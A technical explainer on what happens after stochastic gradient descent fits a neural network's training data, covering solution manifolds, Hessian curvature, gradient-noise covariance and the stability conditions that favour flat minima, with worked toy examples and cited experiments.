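# Where stochastic gradient descent settles after a network fits its training data

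## What is left undetermined once a network fits its training data?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training is the search for parameter values that make the function's outputs match a set of known examples. The standard method for this is stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a variant of it. A network with more parameters than examples can usually match every example, and infinitely many parameter settings do so equally well. Since the training data don't single out one of these settings, the one that SGD arrives at or near depends on the starting point and the details of the algorithm.

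Let D be the number of parameters and θ the list of their values, which is a point in a space of D dimensions. There are n training examples. Example i has an input xᵢ and a target yᵢ, and the network's output on it is f(θ, xᵢ), for now a single number. A loss function converts the mismatch on that example into a non-negative number ℓᵢ(θ). With squared loss, for instance, ℓᵢ(θ) = ½(f(θ, xᵢ) − yᵢ)². The training loss L(θ) is the average of these numbers over all n examples. Its gradient ∇L(θ), the vector of its D partial derivatives, points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so gradient descent takes a step the other way and repeats:

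θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

The learning rate η scales the step. Going through every example before each step is slow when n is large. SGD instead draws a random subset of B examples, a mini-batch, at every step and averages the gradient over that subset alone. Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks*, give the update in this form:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · (1/B) Σ ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ), summing over the examples i in the mini-batch

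The mini-batch gradient is right on average, but any single one differs from the full gradient, and that difference is the gradient noise.

### Training error and training loss

For a network that sorts inputs into classes, "fitting the data" can mean reaching zero training error, where it misclassifies no training examples, or bringing the training loss, the quantity SGD minimises, close to zero. A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so an example stops counting as an error once the right class is ahead, by however little. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right class, so an example classified correctly with probability 0.6 still has a loss of about 0.51. *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2020) introduces a training method based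 on this difference. The method, called flooding, reverses the gradient whenever the loss falls below a chosen positive level. The loss then hovers around that level, and the network can still classify every training example correctly.

A parameter setting interpolates the training data when it fits every example exactly, so that each ℓᵢ is at its minimum. Much of the theory uses squared loss because it can reach zero at finite parameter values. Cross-entropy reaches zero only when the predicted probability of the correct label is exactly 1, which requires infinitely large outputs, so some loss remains even at 100% training accuracy. In an experiment in *Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks* (2020), an image network called VGG-16 reached that accuracy with a training loss of about 0.001.

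Large networks easily fit their training data. CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as frogs and ships (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*). Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained an image network with 1,649,402 parameters on it. In their plainest run, the network classified 100% of the training images and 85.75% of the test images correctly. When they replaced the training labels with random ones, the same network again fitted 100% of the training images, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing among ten classes would give. A simpler architecture, with three hidden layers of 512 units, also fitted the true labels perfectly but classified only 52.39% of the test images correctly.

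A perfect fit to the training data guarantees very little about how a network will perform on new inputs. When a network fits perfectly and also performs well on test data, researchers call it benign interpolation. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the classical rule of picking a model with the lowest training error does not specify how to break ties, and that in deep learning SGD breaks them.

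This picture mostly doesn't apply to language models that see each piece of training text only once. *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes* (2024) argues that such a model is in effect training on the test loss, because every example is new to it. Memorisation returns when the text is repeated. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), a model made 100 passes over a limited body of text, and its loss on held-out text was lowest at pass 16 and rose afterwards.

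### Counting the conditions

Fitting n training examples exactly means solving n equations, f(θ, xᵢ) = yᵢ, for the network's D parameters θ. If the network were linear in its parameters, each equation would restrict θ to a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the whole space. With three parameters, one example would restrict θ to a plane, and two would restrict it to the line where two planes cross. In real networks the surfaces are curved, but the same counting works close to any solution.

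The dimension of the solution set depends on how the sheets cross. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the network's output (not the loss) on example i with respect to the parameters. This vector is perpendicular to the sheet for example i. If g₁, …, gₙ are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, each example removes one more dimension. The solutions then form a smooth surface of dimension D − n, called the solution manifold. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, derive this dimension from the preimage theorem, a standard result in geometry.

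Cooper (2018) proved in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* that the independence assumption typically holds for networks whose output varies smoothly with the parameters. If it fails for some dataset, an arbitrarily small change to the targets restores it. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any solutions exist, so Cooper separately proved that they do for a class of networks whose last hidden layer is at least as wide as the number of examples. The smoothness requirement excludes the popular ReLU activation, which has a corner at zero, but allows versions with the corner rounded off.

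A network with D parameters and q outputs per example must satisfy qn equations to fit n examples, so the dimension of the set of solutions drops to D − qn. The standard CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images and ten classes. Fitting ten target numbers for each image would impose 500,000 conditions on the 1,649,402 parameters in Zhang and colleagues' network. If those conditions were independent, the solutions would form a surface of 1,149,402 dimensions.

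*The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2020) describes the surface as smooth but possibly disconnected. However, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) reviews experiments that joined separately trained networks by curved paths of near-zero loss. It also cites a proof by Nguyen that all global minima lie in a single connected set for sufficiently large networks with piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU.

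*Information Loss --> Basin flatness* (Hebbar, 2022) gives an accessible account of what happens when the output gradients are dependent. In the earlier case of three parameters and two examples, if the two sheets are parallel and share a solution, they coincide. The second example then rules out no solutions, and they fill a plane instead of a line. An exact duplicate in the training set has this effect trivially. Hebbar describes a more interesting cause, in which the network discards the difference between two inputs. If both inputs produce identical activations at some layer, their output gradients agree in every parameter after that layer, which makes dependence much more likely.

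Dependent gradients are necessary but not sufficient for a surface of more than D − n dimensions. Hebbar's experiments on tiny datasets suggest that, as the number of parameters grows, dependence becomes rarer at the solutions training finds. This mildly supports the usual assumption, but the networks were far smaller than any in use.

### Curvature at a fitted solution

The same vectors determine the shape of the loss around a solution. The Hessian H is the D × D matrix of second derivatives of L. For a unit vector v, vᵀHv is the curvature of the loss along v. Moving a small distance s from a minimum along v raises the loss by about ½s²·vᵀHv.

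Take squared loss and write rᵢ = f(θ, xᵢ) − yᵢ for the remaining mismatch on example i. Differentiating L once gives

∇L = (1/n) Σ rᵢ gᵢ

and differentiating again gives

H = (1/n) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ + (1/n) Σ rᵢ ∇²f(θ, xᵢ)

Here gᵢgᵢᵀ is the outer product of gᵢ with itself, the matrix whose entry in row j and column k is the j-th component of gᵢ times the k-th. At an interpolating solution every rᵢ is zero and the second sum vanishes. The Hessian is then just the average of the outer products, and the curvature along v is

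vᵀHv = (1/n) Σ (gᵢ · v)²

A sum of squares is never negative, and this one is zero only if v is perpendicular to every gᵢ. If the gradients are linearly independent, they span an n-dimensional space. The curvature is positive along every direction in that space and zero along the D − n independent directions perpendicular to it.

Those D − n directions run along the solution manifold. They are called flat directions (tangent directions, in geometry) because, to leading order, moving along one changes neither the output on any training example nor the loss. The n directions spanned by the gᵢ lead off the manifold, and the loss rises along them. They are called restoring directions (normal directions) because gradient descent moves the parameters back along them. If x is the displacement from the nearest solution, the gradient is Hx plus terms of order |x|². *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat,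 2025) concludes from this that, close to the manifold, the loss gradient is very nearly perpendicular to every flat direction.

When the output gradients for different training examples are linearly dependent, the loss can rise even along a direction of zero curvature. Caporali, Altschuler and Hanin (2026), in *A new algorithmic approach for finding flat minima*, give an example with one hidden layer in which every training target is the same number c. The network fits the data if the output bias is c and all other weights and biases are zero. At that point the output gradients for all n examples are multiples of one vector, so the Hessian has a single positive eigenvalue however large n is. Changing only the first-layer weights leaves the output at c, and changing only the second-layer weights adds a constant that the output bias can cancel. Changing both together makes the output depend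 on the input, which breaks the fit, but the loss rises only with the fourth power of the distance, so the curvature in that direction is zero. For the same reason, *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026) has to separate directions that preserve the fit from zero-curvature directions that break it.

Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, found that most eigenvalues of measured Hessians cluster near zero and a few are large, so the restoring pull is strong in a few directions and very weak in many others. Architecture can also limit the number of restoring directions. *The Hessian perspective into the Nature of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) cites a finding that in fully connected networks the number of non-zero eigenvalues grows in proportion to the number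 of neurons, while the number of parameters grows with its square. Under cross-entropy, the mismatch term never quite disappears. The VGG-16 network with perfect training accuracy still had a Hessian eigenvalue of −0.004 or lower, and an average of outer products cannot have negative eigenvalues.

### A two-parameter picture

The smallest case has two parameters, u and v, and one training example, with input 1 and target output 1. The network multiplies its input by u and then by v, so the loss is ½(uv − 1)². The solutions form the hyperbola uv = 1, a curve of dimension D − n = 2 − 1 = 1. It has two branches, one with both parameters positive and one with both negative, so even this solution manifold is disconnected.

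The output gradient is (v, u). At a solution, the Hessian has the eigenvalue u² + v² in the restoring direction (v, u) and the eigenvalue 0 in the flat direction (u, −v). The curvature in the restoring direction is 2 at (1, 1), 4.25 at (2, ½) and about 16 at (4, ¼). All three points fit the example perfectly, but the valley narrows steadily away from the middle of the branch.

Starting from (2, ½), a step of length 0.1 raises the loss to about 0.022 in the restoring direction but only to about 0.000003 in the flat direction. The flat direction still raises the loss slightly because the hyperbola curves away from the straight step.

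Because the surface of solutions is curved, the loss is not convex. The points (2, ½) and (½, 2) both have zero loss, but the point halfway between them, (1.25, 1.25), has a loss of about 0.16. The midpoint still has positive loss when the two solutions are closer together. Belkin (2021), in *Fit without fear*, points out more generally that a curved set of minimisers rules out convexity even locally, so the classical analysis of gradient descent near an isolated minimum does not carry over.

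The model is too simple to show that solutions can differ in their predictions. Every point on the hyperbola gives the same function, since multiplying by u and then by v always amounts to multiplying by 1, although the curvature differs between points. In a larger network, two points on the solution manifold can give the same outputs on all the training examples but different outputs on other inputs.

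Under squared loss, every example's gradient is zero exactly on the zero-loss surface, so SGD stops there. Chemnitz and Engel (2025) show in *Characterizing Dynamical Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Overparameterized Learning* that, under mild assumptions, SGD has probability zero of landing on the surface in finitely many steps, so its behaviour nearby matters. Near the surface, the gradient brings the parameters back only if the steps do not overshoot, which depends on the learning rate and on the curvature, and the curvature varies from point to point. It remains to determine which points on the surface can keep SGD nearby at a given learning rate, how far SGD strays from the surface around those points, and how it moves along the surface. Li and colleagues observe that nothing pushes back against movement along the surface, so even a very small velocity accumulates.

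## What keeps SGD moving after every example is fitted?

SGD stops on the solution manifold because, under squared loss, the gradient on one example is the mismatch times the gradient of the output:

∇ℓᵢ(θ) = rᵢ gᵢ

Every rᵢ is zero there, so every mini-batch gradient is zero and the gradient noise vanishes. The same happens with any smooth loss once the network has minimised it on every individual example.

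SGD can keep moving even where the gradient of the training loss is zero. Suppose a training set consists of the same input twice, once with target 0 and once with target 2. The network's best output is 1, which leaves errors of 1 and −1 and gradients of g and −g. These cancel in the full gradient, so full-batch gradient descent stops, but SGD with one example per step keeps moving. The *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023) measures the distance from interpolation as the lowest achievable training loss minus the average of the lowest losses achievable on each example alone. Here that gap is ½, and it is zero exactly when interpolation is possible. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2025) instead defines the interpolation regime as the case in which the variance of the per-example gradients is zero at the minimiser.

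*On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD* (2019) splits the noise into two factors: the matrix of per-example gradients and the random weights that mini-batch sampling assigns to them. The sampling is equally random throughout training. Only the gradients depend on the parameters, so the noise vanishes when every per-example gradient is zero.

### Noise that fades with the loss

The noise also weakens on the way to the manifold. If no output gradient is longer than some constant M, the average squared length of a per-example gradient is

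(1/n) Σ rᵢ² |gᵢ|² ≤ 2M² L

and the variance of the noise cannot exceed this. Wojtowytsch (2021), in *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type. Part I*, gives the name "machine learning type" to noise whose variance is at most proportional to the loss. Classical analyses of SGD assume only that the variance stays below a fixed constant, which allows noise to persist at the minimum. With a constant learning rate, they then guarantee only that the loss falls to a floor proportional to η, and getting lower requires shrinking η over time.

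With machine-learning-type noise, a small constant learning rate is enough. Suppose that the noise variance is at most sL, that |∇L|² is at least ΛL, and that K bounds how fast the gradient changes. A step lowers the loss by about η|∇L|² and raises it again by at most ½Kη² times the sum of |∇L|² and the noise variance. Every term scales with L, which gives

E[L(θₜ₊₁)] ≤ (1 − Λη + ½K(Λ + s)η²) · E[L(θₜ)]

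For small enough η the bracket is below 1, and the expected loss shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step.

The condition |∇L|² ≥ ΛL rules out any stationary point with positive loss, which is too strong to assume for a network's whole loss landscape. It is more plausible near the solution manifold, provided the output gradients there stay far from linearly dependent. Treating M as a constant is also a simplification. Wojtowytsch points out that the gradient of the output with respect to early layers grows with the last layer's weights, so the bound on the noise should grow with the parameters too.

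Intuitions from thermal physics apply poorly to this type of noise. Thermal vibrations never stop, and a particle subject to them settles into a Boltzmann distribution, which favours low energy but gives every state some probability. In *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type. Part II*, Wojtowytsch (2021) found that in a simplified continuous-time model, any long-run distribution lies entirely on the solution manifold if the learning rate is below a threshold. The model's noise is equally strong in all directions, unlike real gradient noise. Huang and Deng argue that SGD need not have a Boltzmann-type equilibrium, partly because its noise is uneven across directions and depends on the parameters.

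### Sources of lasting noise

In practice, something usually prevents the gradients from vanishing. The simplest case to analyse is injected label noise, where the training procedure adds a fresh random error to the target every time it uses an example. Li and colleagues study a version in which the error is +δ or −δ with equal probability. Even when the network fits the true targets exactly, its output still differs from the noisy target by δ at every step.

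Static label errors have this effect only if the network can't fit them. Large networks can fit even random labels, and a network that fits wrong targets exactly under squared loss has no gradient noise left. Noise remains if the network is too small, or if the dataset pairs the same input with different targets, such as the 0 and 2 above. *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (2021) finds that the noise near a minimum then contains a term proportional to the remaining training loss.

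Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each step and scales up the rest to compensate. A network that fits the data with all its units will generally miss the targets when some are absent. For example, suppose dropout is applied to the two-parameter network with uv = 1 and target 1, replacing u with zero with probability 0.1 and otherwise multiplying it by 1/0.9. The output is 0 in a tenth of the steps and about 1.11 in the rest, so it misses the target at every step even though it averages 1.

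Data augmentation replaces each training image with a randomly cropped, flipped or recoloured version. Each version adds a condition for the network to fit, and there can easily be more conditions than parameters. The network may then be unable to fit them all, so the noise can persist. With only a few versions, the noise would vanish if the network fitted all of them. *On regularization of gradient descent, layer imbalance and flat minima* (2020) lists augmentation and dropout among the ways to make up for the weaker noise of large batches. The paper takes the variance of mini-batch noise to be proportional to 1/B − 1/n, where B is the batch size and n is the number of training examples, so the variance is zero when the batch is the whole training set.

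Cross-entropy loss still produces gradients after every example is fitted, even without added randomness. If the network assigns probability p to the correct class, the derivative of the loss with respect to that class's score is p − 1, which is never zero at finite scores. At p = 0.999, the loss is about 0.001 and the derivative is −0.001. The gradient over the full training set can also be nonzero, so the parameters can keep moving even without sampling noise.

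The remaining noise can be very weak, however. Under cross-entropy, the squared derivative on a confidently classified example is of order ℓᵢ², whereas under squared loss it is 2ℓᵢ. If every example had a loss of 0.001, these values would be roughly 0.000001 and 0.002. Real losses are less evenly spread. *Power-law escape rate of SGD* (2021) argues that during training a minority of poorly fitted examples accounts for most of the loss and most of the noise, which makes the two proportional whatever the loss function. Its cross-entropy experiments on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, showed this proportionality in an intermediate stage of training.

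Weight decay shrinks every parameter by the same small fraction at each step. It adds no noise of its own, because its effect doesn't depend on which examples SGD draws, but it can still move the parameters along the manifold. It also pulls them slightly off the manifold, so small mismatches remain and continue to produce some mini-batch noise.

These sources act at very different speeds. Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier (2024), in *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection*, compared them in the limit of small learning rate η, starting near the solution manifold. Dropout with a small drop probability p moves the parameters a noticeable distance along the manifold in about 1/(ηp) steps. Injected label noise of variance σ² takes far longer, about 1/(η²σ²) steps. Mini-batch sampling alone produces no movement in the limit, even over that longer period. Their proof for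 mini-batches covers a variant in which each example enters the batch independently, so the batch size varies from step to step. It also requires a manifold of parameters with zero loss, which excludes cross-entropy.

### The covariance of the noise

The effect of the noise also depends on its direction. The noise's covariance matrix C gives its variance along any unit vector v as vᵀCv, just as the Hessian gives the curvature along v.

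Injected label noise gives the cleaner formula. Let θ be a point on the solution manifold, so that f(θ, xᵢ) = yᵢ for every example, and let the training procedure replace yᵢ by yᵢ + ε, where ε has mean zero and variance σ². The gradient on that example becomes

(f(θ, xᵢ) − yᵢ − ε) gᵢ = −ε gᵢ

Its mean is zero, so all of it is noise. The outer product of this vector with itself is ε² gᵢgᵢᵀ. Since ε is independent of the choice of example, averaging over both gives

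σ² · (1/n) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ = σ² H

because at an interpolating solution the Hessian is exactly the average of the outer products. With B examples per step and independent errors, the covariance is σ²H/B. Setting B = n makes this small but not zero, so label noise outlasts even full-batch training.

In the two-parameter network, the output gradient at (2, ½) is (½, 2), and label noise pushes the parameters back and forth along that direction. The variance of these pushes is 4.25σ² at (2, ½) and 2σ² at (1, 1), which is σ² times the curvature at each point. The variance along the flat direction is zero.

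For mini-batch sampling the corresponding expression, with examples drawn independently, is

C = (1/B) [ (1/n) Σ rᵢ² gᵢgᵢᵀ − ∇L ∇Lᵀ ]

Turning this into a multiple of the Hessian takes two assumptions, which Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, set out. One is that the full gradient is much smaller than the individual gradients, so that the last term is negligible. The other is that the size of an example's mismatch is unrelated to its output gradient, so that the average of the products is roughly the product of the averages. The average of rᵢ² is 2L, and therefore

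C ≈ (2L/B) · (1/n) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ ≈ (2L/B) H

The last step also requires small mismatches, because the Hessian contains a second term that disappears only at interpolation. Wojtowytsch objects to using the Hessian here because it typically has negative eigenvalues arbitrarily close to the manifold, and a variance can't be negative. The average of outer products has no negative eigenvalues.

In both formulas, the noise is concentrated in the restoring directions, but mini-batch noise goes to zero as the training loss does, while label noise keeps a fixed strength. At a training loss of 0.001, for example, mini-batch noise has a covariance of about 0.002 H/B, and label errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 contribute 0.01 H/B.

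### How closely the noise follows the curvature

Wu and colleagues tested the mini-batch formula with a single number, the alignment factor. Writing G for the average of the outer products and taking B = 1, it is

µ = tr(CG) / (2L · tr(G²))

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. It equals 1 if the formula is exact, and it is close to 0 if the noise avoids the curved directions or is much weaker than the loss would suggest. They proved that µ is at least 1 for linear networks with Gaussian inputs and unlimited training data. For random-feature models, in which only the last layer learns, their lower bound shrinks in proportion to 1/d for inputs of dimension d and needs on the order of d⁵ examples.

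Their experiments went further than the proofs. In a small convolutional network, µ fell only from about 1.05 to 1.0 as the number of parameters grew more than a hundredfold. In larger image networks trained on CIFAR-10, including VGG-19 and ResNet-110, µ was clearly positive throughout training and nearly independent of network size. They explain this by the output gradients not differing too much in length, measured by how far they point in curved directions, so that whichever examples carry the remaining loss produce noise in the restoring directions. This explanation doesn't depend on all examples being fitted equally well, which they never observed.

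One number cannot show that two very large matrices agree. A year later, two of the same researchers, Wang and Wu (2023), wrote in *A Theoretical Analysis of Noise Geometry in Stochastic Gradient Descent* that the full formula "can be neither theoretically justified nor empirically verified". They proved the weaker claim for finite datasets instead. In linear models and certain two-layer networks, µ stays between constant bounds, and the number of examples needed for this does not depend on the network's width. The two-layer result excludes ordinary ReLU, whose slope is zero for negative inputs.

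Two other papers find the same tendency in different settings. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) proves that, in the model it uses to study scaling laws, the variance in every direction is proportional to the curvature, up to constant factors. *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Score Matching in Diffusion Models* (2026) derives a positive correlation between variance and curvature for diffusion models, which generate data by reversing a gradual addition of noise, and confirms it in measurements across several layers.

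Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) challenge proportionality most directly in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*. They compared noise variance and curvature along the 1,000 most curved directions within single fully connected layers of trained networks. The variance followed a power of the curvature, with an exponent near 1 for squared loss but up to about 1.4 for cross-entropy. They explain this using the Hessians of individual examples. The full Hessian is their average, while the noise covariance is roughly proportional to the average of their squares, so examples with high curvature count for more in the noise. If a power law holds and the individual Hessians have no negative eigenvalues, the exponent must lie between 1 and 2.

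They traced the difference between the losses to the largest eigenvalue of each example's Hessian. Under cross-entropy, examples with a larger top eigenvalue also line up better with the sharp directions of the full loss. When they replaced all these eigenvalues with their mean, the exponent for cross-entropy dropped towards 1, while the results for squared loss hardly changed. The reason cross-entropy creates this link is still unknown. The exponent also varies from layer to layer, so no single power law describes a whole network.

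With an exponent of 1.4, a direction with 100 times the curvature of another would have about 630 times the noise variance instead of 100 times. Under exact proportionality and a small learning rate, the stronger pull back in sharp directions cancels the stronger noise there, so SGD strays equally far in every direction with a pull back. With the higher exponent, it strays furthest in the sharpest directions.

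Stability bounds such as those of Wu and colleagues need only a lower limit on µ, so they can hold even if the noise covariance isn't strictly proportional to the Hessian. The drift that label noise causes along the manifold depends more on this proportionality. Li and colleagues show that the drift lowers the Hessian trace when the covariance is a constant multiple of the Hessian, whereas noise of equal strength in all directions favours a small product of the non-zero eigenvalues. For squared loss with injected label noise, the proportionality is exact and the trace result holds. Extending it to ordinary mini-batch training with cross-entropy would require a match between noise and curvature that the measurements don't support.

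## Which fitted solutions are stable on average?

SGD can stay near a solution only if small displacements from it don't grow. Linear stability analysis checks this by replacing the loss around the solution with its quadratic approximation. Each update then multiplies the displacement by a matrix, and the solution is stable if repeated multiplication keeps the displacement bounded.

### The limit for gradient descent

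Close to a solution, the gradient of the training loss is Hx, where x is the displacement, so a full-batch step turns x into x − ηHx. Along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ, this multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηλ. If λ is below 1/η, the displacement shrinks steadily. Between 1/η and 2/η, each step overshoots the solution but lands closer to it. Above 2/η, the displacement grows exponentially. Gradient descent can therefore settle at a solution only if the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue, is at most 2/η.

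In the two-parameter network with solutions uv = 1, a learning rate of 0.2 sets the sharpness limit at 10. Gradient descent can stay near (1, 1), where the sharpness is 2, and near (2, ½), where it is 4.25, but not near (4, ¼), where it is about 16.

Wu, Ma and E (2018), in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, measured the sharpness at which gradient descent ends up. They trained a fully connected network with 898,510 parameters on 1,000 Fashion-MNIST images and a convolutional network with 71,410 parameters on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. Both used squared loss, and training continued until the loss was below 0.0001. The figures are averages over five runs:

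| Learning rate | Limit 2/η | Sharpness, Fashion-MNIST | Sharpness, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 53.5 | 198.9 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 39.3 | 39.8 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 19.6 | 19.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 | diverged |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | diverged |

The theory requires only that no average exceed the limit. None does, and most are just below it. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) cites later work showing that sharpness typically rises to 2/η during full-batch training and then hovers there.

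### How random batches tighten the limit

SGD doesn't see the average curvature at each step. It sees the curvature of the examples it happens to draw. Suppose there is one parameter, SGD draws one example per step, and example i has curvature aᵢ. A step multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηaᵢ. Let a be the mean of these curvatures and s their standard deviation, which Wu, Ma and E call the non-uniformity. The expected displacement changes by the factor 1 − ηa, exactly as in gradient descent, but the expected squared displacement changes by the average of (1 − ηaᵢ)², which is

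(1 − ηa)² + η²s²

Mean-square stability requires this to be at most 1. Rearranging gives

a + s²/a ≤ 2/η

so disagreement between examples has the same effect as extra curvature. If all the examples have the same curvature, s is zero and the condition is the one for gradient descent.

Their toy problem has two examples, with losses f₁(x) = min{x², 0.1(x − 1)²} and f₂(x) = min{x², 1.9(x − 1)²}. Both losses are zero at x = 0 and at x = 1, so both points are interpolating solutions. At x = 0, each example has curvature 2. At x = 1, the curvatures are 0.2 and 3.8, which also average 2. (The paper's text gives the average as 1, but its own functions give 2.)

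With η = 0.7, each step of full-batch gradient descent multiplies a small displacement from either solution by 1 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.4, so gradient descent can stay at either. But at x = 1, SGD multiplies the displacement by 0.86 when it draws the first example and by −1.66 when it draws the second. The squares of these factors average about 1.75, so in the linearised problem the expected squared displacement grows from 10⁻¹⁰ to 1 in about 41 steps. At x = 0, both examples give a factor of −0.4, so SGD converges. When Wu, Ma and E started SGD at a distance of 0.00001 from x = 1, it left and converged to x = 0. SGD is mean-square stable at x = 1 only if the learning rate is at most about 0.55, compared with a limit of 1 for gradient descent.

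Larger batches average out some of the disagreement. If SGD draws B of the n examples without replacement, the variance s² in the condition shrinks by the factor

p = (n − B) / (B(n − 1))

This is zero when the batch is the whole dataset and about 1/B when the batch is a small part of it. In the small-batch case, the condition limits the non-uniformity to roughly √B/η. Raising the learning rate tightens the limits on both sharpness and non-uniformity, whereas reducing the batch size tightens only the limit on non-uniformity.

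With many parameters, each example has its own Hessian Hᵢ, and the non-uniformity becomes the square root of the largest eigenvalue of the average of Hᵢ² minus H². The corresponding condition guarantees that the expected squared distance never rises in a single step, whatever the direction of the displacement. This is sufficient for stability but not necessary, because a rise in one step can be followed by larger falls. In one dimension the expected factor is the same at every step, so the condition is exact. For a real network, a non-uniformity above √B/η suggests that SGD may leave the solution but doesn't prove that it will.

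### Switching from gradient descent to SGD

The warning sign nonetheless predicted the outcome well in experiments. Wu, Ma and E first used gradient descent with η = 0.1 to find two solutions, one for Fashion-MNIST and one for a corrupted version with 200 extra, randomly labelled examples. The solutions had sharpness 19.7 and 19.9, just below the limit of 20, and non-uniformity 45.2 and 51.7. They then restarted training from these points using SGD with the same learning rate.

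The limit on non-uniformity is about 10 for a batch size of 1, 20 for a batch size of 4 and 100 for a batch size of 100. SGD left the first solution with batch sizes of 1 and 4. It left the second with a batch size of 4 but stayed there with a batch size of 100. Gradient descent also left both solutions with learning rates of 0.3 and 0.5, which lower the limit on sharpness to 6.7 and 4, far below the sharpness of either solution. Each escape took a few iterations, after which training accuracy recovered at a flatter solution. Test accuracy changed by about a percentage point or less in most of these runs.

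They also measured solutions that SGD found from scratch. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with η = 0.01, the non-uniformity was about 350 for gradient descent and about 100 for SGD with a batch size of 4, below the limit of 200 for that batch size. Smaller batches also produced lower sharpness, which the condition alone doesn't explain. Sharpness and non-uniformity were roughly proportional across the solutions, so limiting non-uniformity probably limited sharpness too. Most of the evidence comes from small networks from 2018 trained on about 1,000 examples. The largest network in this comparison was a 14-layer residual network trained on 10,000 images.

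### Bounds that need only the Hessian

Non-uniformity takes a great deal of computation to calculate, and later work looked for limits expressed in more familiar quantities. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, found a necessary and sufficient condition, but checking it requires maximising over all possible second-moment matrices of the displacement. For squared loss, they also derived a simpler consequence, that the average squared derivative of the network's output with respect to each parameter is at most 2/η. Adding this up over all D parameters limits the Hessian trace to 2D/η. For a network with 1.65 million parameters and η = 0.1, that limit is about 33 million, which rules out very little.

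The alignment between gradient noise and curvature gives a limit that doesn't grow with the network. Wu, Zhang and Su (2022), in *When does SGD favor flat minima?*, an earlier version of the paper that introduced the alignment factor µ, split the expected loss after a step into two parts. One is the loss that the full gradient step would leave, which can't be negative. The other is the contribution of the noise, ½η² tr(HC), where C is the noise covariance. Inserting the definition of µ gives

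E[L(θₜ₊₁)] ≥ (η²µ‖H‖²/B) · L(θₜ)

Here ‖H‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. If the factor in brackets is above 1, the expected loss grows exponentially. A stable solution must therefore have ‖H‖ ≤ √(B/µ₀)/η, where µ₀ is a lower bound on the alignment factor.

This result assumes squared loss and, for deep networks, relies on measured values of µ. For large networks trained on all ten classes of CIFAR-10, µ was around 0.01, which makes the limit ten times looser than with perfect alignment. With the measured values, the limit was still fairly close to the Frobenius norms of the solutions SGD reached.

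The same inequality explains why SGD escapes so fast. Mini-batch noise grows with the loss, so a step that raises the loss also strengthens the noise in the next step. If the noise had a fixed maximum strength, and the sharpness were within the limit for gradient descent, the expected loss in the linearised problem could rise only linearly with time. When Wu, Zhang and Su switched from gradient descent to SGD near sharp solutions, SGD reached a region of high loss within ten steps.

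Wu and Su (2023) removed the alignment assumption in *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They proved that, for squared loss and a batch size of 1, a solution stable in mean square has a Hessian trace of at most 2/η. SGD therefore limits the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues to 2/η, whereas gradient descent limits only the largest eigenvalue to this value.

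The proof can start from a random displacement with variance 1 in every direction, so that the expected squared distance is D. A linearised step on example i subtracts η(gᵢ · x)gᵢ from the displacement x, where gᵢ is the output gradient. This changes the expected squared distance by −2η|gᵢ|² + η²|gᵢ|⁴. If the average of this change over the examples is positive, the map that updates the second moments has an eigenvalue above 1, because the map is symmetric, and some displacements then grow without limit. Stability therefore requires

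average of |gᵢ|⁴ ≤ (2/η) · average of |gᵢ|²

The average of |gᵢ|² is the Hessian trace, and the average of |gᵢ|⁴ is at least the square of the trace. Dividing by the trace gives tr(H) ≤ 2/η.

The trace limit is necessary but not sufficient, because the last step discards the differences between the examples. In the toy problem at x = 1, the trace is 2, below the limit of 2/0.7 ≈ 2.86, yet the solution is unstable because the two values of |gᵢ|², 0.2 and 3.8, differ widely. If all output gradients have the same length, a trace of at most 2/η is also sufficient, because a step on any example then cannot lengthen the displacement.

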